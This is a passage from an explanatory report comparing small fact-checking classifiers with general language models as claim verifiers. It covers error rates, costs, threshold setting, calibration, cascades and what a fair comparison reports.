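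Such differences matter when using a checker to measure how often a system makes things up. On the interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the remaining errors by about 12 percentage points, while a RoBERTa version of MiniCheck with the same balanced accuracy overestimated them by 11. Checkers trained on generated errors also still rely on shared words. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording came mostly from the document.

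### Results on other datasets

Seo and colleagues' study also includes three datasets that show how well specialised training carries over: SciFact; HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles; and CoverBench, which includes claims about financial tables and structured data. The table gives macro-F1 on the corrected examples. The prompt for o1 included worked examples.

| Checker | LLM-AggreFact sample | SciFact | HoVer | CoverBench |
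|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 82.0% | 89.8% | 74.9% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ANLI | 80.8% | 86.5% | 75.6% | 58.5% |
| The same, with multi-step examples added | 81.1% | 87.5% | 81.0% | 66.0% |
| o1 | 85.4% | 93.2% | 85.3% | 75.1% |

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was 3.4 points behind o1 on both LLM-AggreFact and SciFact, but 10 points behind on HoVer and 16 on CoverBench. This weakness did not show in its ranking near the top of the leaderboard in early 2025, since few claims in LLM-AggreFact require calculation or evidence from several documents.

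The third row is ClearCheck, which Seo and colleagues trained on 25,200 additional synthetic examples. A language model takes a fact from one Wikipedia article, asks a question about it, answers the question from another article and repeats the process. Checking the resulting claim requires all the articles, and removing some of them or changing a detail makes an unsupported example. The added examples raised the score by 5.4 points on HoVer and 7.5 on CoverBench, but by only 0.3 on the LLM-AggreFact sample, so a developer who looked only at the leaderboard would have seen little benefit from them.

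## Small checkers compared with general language models

When a small checker scores about as well as a general language model, the choice between them depends on price and on which errors each makes.

In autumn 2026, Do Rosario and Atef compared TypeSafe's decision model Jev, a small commercial checker, with GPT-6 Astra. They tested both models on 495 claims, 45 from each of LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets, with the same evidence and the same definition of support. Jev counts as small because of its price, since the leaderboard doesn't list its size.

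| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.27% | 73.83% |
| Supported claims accepted (of 297) | 243 | 218 |
| Unsupported claims accepted (of 198) | 46 | 28 |
| False-verification rate | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

Astra cost 187 times as much as Jev. Its balanced accuracy was 0.56 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's, so either model could be several points better. The gap in false verification is much clearer, at 9.1 points with an interval of 4.5 to 13.6.

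A higher reasoning setting raised Astra's score only to 74.11% and its cost to $10.70. However, the prompt called for a one-word answer with no reasoning, and the median call used just 21 hidden reasoning tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Astra would do if it could work through a difficult claim.

### Equal scores, unequal errors

The two models disagreed on 75 claims, or 15.2%. The published counts are enough to work out which model accepted each one.

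| | Only Jev accepted | Only Astra accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 37 | 12 |
| Unsupported claims | 22 | 4 |

Jev and Astra disagreed on 75 claims. Jev was right on 41 of them and Astra on 34. In 59 of the 75 cases, Jev accepted the claim and Astra rejected it, so most of the disagreement comes from Astra being stricter. Jev correctly accepted 25 more supported claims than Astra (8.4% of all supported claims), but it also wrongly accepted 18 more unsupported claims (9.1% of all unsupported claims). Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, so these differences nearly cancel.

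Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern on a sample of 2,992 claims. Their general-purpose model accepted 79.7% of supported claims and rejected 79.5% of unsupported ones, while their two decision models accepted about 89% and rejected about 67%. All three balanced accuracies were within two points of one another. Hobbs and Hinson withhold the models' names, so some may be the same models Do Rosario and Atef tested.

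Whether Astra's strictness is worth having depends on what each error costs. Let $v$ be the cost of accepting an unsupported claim and $r$ the cost of rejecting a supported one. On the 495 claims, Astra made 18 fewer errors of the first kind and 25 more of the second, so it did less damage if

$$18v > 25r$$

or if a wrong acceptance costs at least 1.4 times as much as a wrong rejection. But 40% of these claims were unsupported. If only 5% were, and both models kept the same error rates, the ratio would have to be about 18. A strict checker has few errors to catch in text that is already mostly right, and many chances to raise false alarms.

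The model's price matters mainly when errors are cheap. Suppose a wrong rejection costs 10 cents and 40% of claims are unsupported. Astra is worth its price only if a wrong acceptance costs more than 38 cents, compared with 14 cents if both models were free. If a wrong rejection costs $10, Astra's price raises the break-even point by only about 24 cents.

The evidence for using a stronger model is clearest for long summaries. On AggreFact-CNN, Astra scored 68.8% and Jev 48.7%, but the sample had only seven unsupported summaries, and Jev's leaderboard score on that dataset is 67.2%. Hobbs and Hinson's general model scored 75.0% on a larger sample, while their decision models scored 67.1% and 65.8% on the full set.

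### Setting the threshold

Most checkers accept a claim if its probability of support is above a threshold set by the developer. Raising the threshold can reduce wrong acceptances but increase wrong rejections. The table extends the invented test of 80 supported and 20 unsupported claims from the first section. The last two columns give each wrong rejection a weight of one.

| Threshold | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Balanced accuracy | Total cost if the errors cost the same | Total cost if a wrong acceptance costs 10 |
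|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 10 | 73% | 13 | 103 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 80% | 14 | 68 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 3 | 81% | 21 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 1 | 75% | 37 | 46 |

The best threshold is 0.3 if wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally bad, and 0.9 if a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad. The best threshold by balanced accuracy is 0.7, because with four supported claims for every unsupported one, this metric weights a wrong acceptance four times as heavily as a wrong rejection.

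There is also a formula for the threshold, but it works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the claims with a probability of 0.8 really are supported, and so on. Accepting a claim with probability $p$ then costs $(1-p)v$ on average and rejecting it costs $pr$, so the checker should accept when

$$p > \frac{v}{v + r}$$

If a wrong acceptance costs ten times as much, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

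Jev's probabilities are not calibrated well enough to use the formula directly. In one group of claims, the average probability was 0.05, but 29% of the claims were supported. Across ten groups, the predicted and actual shares of supported claims differed by about 10 percentage points on average. Jev also assigned complete certainty to ten wrong answers. A safer method is to count both kinds of error on labelled claims at several thresholds, weight each kind by its seriousness, and pick the threshold with the lowest total.

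The claims used to choose a threshold must be separate from those used for the final test. When a developer tries many thresholds on one sample, the best result is usually due partly to chance. The claims used to choose the threshold should also resemble the text that the checker will receive, with a similar share of unsupported claims, because that share affects which threshold leads to the least harm from errors.

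Astra has no threshold to adjust because its provider does not return probabilities for its answers. A fairer test, which Do Rosario and Atef did not run, would raise Jev's threshold until it accepted only 14.1% of unsupported claims, as Astra did, and then compare how many supported claims each accepted.

### Predicting the checker's own mistakes

A score can separate supported from unsupported claims and still be poor at identifying the checker's own errors. Do Rosario and Atef measured both abilities with AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. Jev's probabilities scored 0.868 at separating supported from unsupported claims. To predict errors, they used Jev's confidence in whichever answer it gave:

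$$c = \max(p, 1 - p)$$

This confidence scored only 0.722 at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones.

The blood-pressure claims show how the two can differ. A checker that ignores conditions might give Claim A a probability of 0.96 and Claim C, which omits "over 60", a probability of 0.95. If it gives low probabilities to most other unsupported claims, it will still rank claims well overall. But its verdict on Claim C is wrong and highly confident, so a rule that sends only uncertain claims for review will miss the error.

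Confidence still has some practical value. If Jev answers only when its confidence is above a certain level, its answers become more reliable.

| Share of claims answered | Accepted claims that were supported | False-verification rate among answered claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 82.8% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 55.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35.2% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

At the strictest setting, Jev alone may be enough to check about a third of the claims. Another model or a person still has to check the rest, which are probably harder.

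### Cascades

A cascade checks every claim with a cheap model, then sends those with uncertain answers to an expensive model. Using stored answers from Jev and Astra, do Rosario and Atef simulated a cascade with Jev first. Astra could not go first because it gives no probabilities to show which of its answers are uncertain.

The confidence threshold for each claim was chosen by cross-fitting, without using that claim. The claims were divided into five parts, and the threshold that worked best on four of them was applied to the fifth, with each part held out in turn. The results were averaged over 200 different divisions.

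| System | Balanced accuracy | False-verification rate | Claims sent to Astra | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.27% | 23.2% | none | $0.05 |
| Cascade, cross-fitted | 74.10% | 19.2% | 29.9% | $2.92 |
| Cascade, tuned and tested on the same claims | 75.82% | 20.2% | 17.2% | $1.62 |
| Random claims sent to Astra | 73.36% | not reported | 30.9% | $2.81 |
| Astra alone | 73.83% | 14.1% | all | $8.93 |
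| Only Jev's errors sent to Astra | 82.91% | 12.1% | 20.2% | $1.60 |

Tuning and testing on the same claims made the cascade look 1.7 points more accurate and 45% cheaper than it did under cross-fitting. The chosen threshold was also unstable. Of 1,000 fits, 669 produced a threshold that sent about 17% of the claims to Astra, and 253 produced one that sent about 65%.

The cross-fitted cascade costs a third as much as Astra alone, with no detectable loss of balanced accuracy. Sending randomly chosen claims to Astra does about as well, because Jev and Astra have nearly the same balanced accuracy, and so does any random mixture of their answers. The cascade costs 61 times as much as Jev alone, which costs five cents, for a gain of 0.83 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 4.9.

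Jev's confidence may still help choose which claims to send. At each of six budgets, selecting claims by confidence did better than random selection by 0.65 to 2.5 points, but the confidence thresholds were tuned on the test claims, and 495 claims are too few to confirm such small gains. The last row of the table shows the most that a better predictor of Jev's errors could add. No real system can reach this limit, because it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

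The cascade also wrongly accepts more claims than Astra does. If the aim is to stop unsupported claims, it is better to send Astra the claims that Jev *accepts*, because they include all of Jev's wrong acceptances. On the published counts, Astra would also accept 206 supported and 24 unsupported claims from that group. The false-verification rate would be 12.1%, lower than for either model alone, and the cost would be about $5.26 per 1,000 claims if the claims sent to Astra cost the average amount to check. However, the pair would raise more false alarms, accepting only 69% of supported claims, compared with 73% for Astra and 82% for Jev.

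Requiring the two models to agree lowered macro-F1 in the study of scientific claims, where the language model was already too cautious. The rule suits a lenient checker better. *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) found that, for medical summaries, average scores under such a rule were closer to experts' scores than those from an NLI model or a prompted model alone.

Developers can also combine several small models instead of using a large one. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a system that pools ten open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. On eight benchmarks, it scored about 2.9 points below a frontier model at roughly 1/64 of the price.

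### Dividing the work between two kinds of model

Another option is to give each model a different part of every check. In *StepGap*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a checker for systems that answer a question through several searches. The checker examines each step of the answer in up to five stages.

1. A language model checks that the step is about the right subject and relation.
2. If the step says that the question cannot be answered, the language model checks whether the evidence justifies that.
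3. The language model checks that the retrieved page is about the right subject and copies out a relevant quotation of 5 to 20 words.
4. A DeBERTa-v3 classifier takes the quotation as the premise and the step's claim as the hypothesis.
5. If a final answer has no quotation to support it, the classifier tries evidence from earlier steps.

StepGap labels a faulty step as a contradicted claim, irrelevant evidence or a missing bridge. A missing bridge means that the evidence is on the right subject but doesn't entail the claim. The remedy is to withdraw the claim if it is contradicted, search again if the evidence is irrelevant, and search for the missing link if there is a missing bridge.

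Ji and colleagues tested it on 181 steps that people had labelled. The F1 scores are for finding steps with any fault.

| Checker | F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 alone, given all the evidence | 61.7 | 54.3–68.2 |
| MiniCheck | 67.3 | 58.3–73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini at every stage | 70.1 | 63.5–76.2 |
| StepGap | 72.0 | 65.6–77.8 |

The intervals for the last two overlap almost entirely. F1 is also a poor measure here, because about 59% of the steps were faulty, so a checker that flagged every step would score about 74. The paper gives balanced accuracies of 60.6% for StepGap and 44.4% for the version that uses only GPT-4.1 mini, but the second figure can't be for the same steps. It is below the 50% expected by chance, yet when that version flagged a step, it was right 69% of the time, which is better than chance. The GPT-only version's published precision and recall imply a balanced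 accuracy of about 63%, compared with about 65% for StepGap.

Ji and colleagues base their argument on tests that removed parts of each checker. Removing any stage of StepGap lowered its F1, while removing three of the four parts of the other version raised its F1 by 0.8 to 1.7 points. This suggests that each StepGap stage contributes something the others don't, although a change of one or two points on 181 steps depends on only a few verdicts.

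In some systems, a plain classifier may do as well as a language model. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (Rashno and Zulkernine, October 2026) checks descriptions of a speaker's emotions against notes on the person's face, voice and words. The researchers compared a DeBERTa-v3 NLI model with a multimodal language model, which can process images as well as text, on 56 claim-evidence pairs. Each model agreed with the human labels on 47 pairs (84%), and the researchers kept the NLI model because it avoided a call to the larger one. That was a reasonable choice, but with only 56 pairs, each model's result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 91%. The researchers don't report whether the two models made the same nine errors.

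### Errors of language models as judges

A larger or more expensive language model isn't always a better judge of evidence. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, a single model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 of 300 claims, while a model from the same family with 27 billion was right on 156. The larger model answered "not enough information" more often (151 claims, compared with 93) and recognised fewer of the 105 supported claims (44, compared with 72).

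*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* compared ten models on the same evidence, and none was best on all three datasets. Among three Qwen models, the largest did best on FEVER and worst on AVeriTeC. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), the most expensive of eight models cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy. The models often rejected sound citations when judging whether a source supported a claim.

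A language model may judge a claim by what it learned in training rather than by the evidence. Deng and colleagues' removal test deletes the sentences that a model cites. A model that relied entirely on those sentences would lose all its accuracy. On FEVER, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 75% of its accuracy after the first deletion, GPT-4o mini lost 55% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 44%. Newer models may do better.

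Ordinary training on the task made the problem worse. It raised Llama's accuracy on FEVER from 83% to 96%, but the trained model lost only 11% of that accuracy after the first deletion. Memory may not be the main reason, because the training data contained only supported and refuted claims, so the model never saw an example in which it should decline to decide. REAL, the method that adds such examples, reached almost the same accuracy, and its model lost 99% of it after the deletion. Training a small checker only on supported and refuted claims could create the same fault.

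*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studied models that grade answers by comparing them with a reference answer. The models graded less accurately when the researchers replaced the reference with a different answer, but the loss almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the model had already learned. The models could evidently follow the procedure, but departed from it when the reference conflicted with what they had learned. In claim checking, this would matter most for new findings, corrected figures and private documents. Small classifiers have some of this weakness too, since they also learn facts in pretraining.

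Language models can treat a missing fact as a refutation. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-4.1 nano to check articles written by language models. The prompt included a rule against this error and three worked examples, and a program changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the model's explanation described the point as missing from the evidence. A human expert then reviewed 33 Wikipedia-based verdicts of each kind.

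| Verdict | Expert agreed |
|---|---|
| Supported | 87.9% |
| Refuted | 81.8% |
| Insufficient | 93.9% |

The expert agreed with 70% of the "refuted" verdicts on a smaller set based on other websites. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the lower agreement to disputes over whether the evidence contradicts a claim or merely omits it. Because they sampled by verdict, the figures measure how often a "refuted" verdict was right but not how many real contradictions the model missed.

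Models can also choose a side when they should not. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language-model judges use the labels for conflicting or insufficient evidence less often than their instructions call for. The larger model in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues had the opposite fault. Developers therefore need to check how often a particular model, with a particular prompt, chooses each label. The test of Jev and Astra used only two labels, so it can't help with this.

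### What a fair comparison reports

A comparison between a small checker and a general language model should report:

- the evidence each system received, which should be the same for all of them
- how the developers chose each threshold, and on which separate data
- both error rates, with the number of supported and unsupported claims
- a confidence interval for the *difference* between the systems, and how much the results change when the test is repeated
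- the cost per 1,000 claims, including retries and any claims sent to a second model
- the score of a known baseline, checked against its published result

Giving models different evidence can distort a comparison, because the evidence can affect scores more than the choice of model does. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested biomedical classifiers and language models that returned only a label on 1,752 health claims, and reported average macro-F1 scores.

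| What the system received | Classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| the claim only | 0.547 | 0.331 |
| the claim and abstracts found by a search | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| the claim and the reference evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

When both kinds of model had the same evidence, whether retrieved or reference, the classifiers led by about 0.04. The lead would have been 0.35 if the classifiers had received the reference evidence and the language models the search results. The larger gap without evidence probably reflects what the classifiers learned in training about the wording and subjects of the claims.

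Running a baseline with a known score can help reveal mistakes in a test. Do Rosario and Atef also ran MiniCheck on their 495 claims, and it scored 61.6%, although its published score on the benchmark's test set is 75.0%. Trying 454 thresholds raised the result by only 0.9 points. They suspected that their adaptation of the software was at fault and left MiniCheck out of the comparison. They might have reported that Jev was almost 12 points better than MiniCheck if they had not known the published score.

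Repeating the test matters when the systems are close. Jev changed seven verdicts between two runs on the same claims, and its score rose from 72.44% to 73.27%, a change larger than its final gap to Astra. Astra's score rose from 73.06% to 73.83% after Do Rosario and Atef added a missing phrase about wrong names to its prompt and ran it again, moving it from just behind Jev to just ahead. Narrowing the interval from about five points either side to one would take roughly 25 times as many claims.
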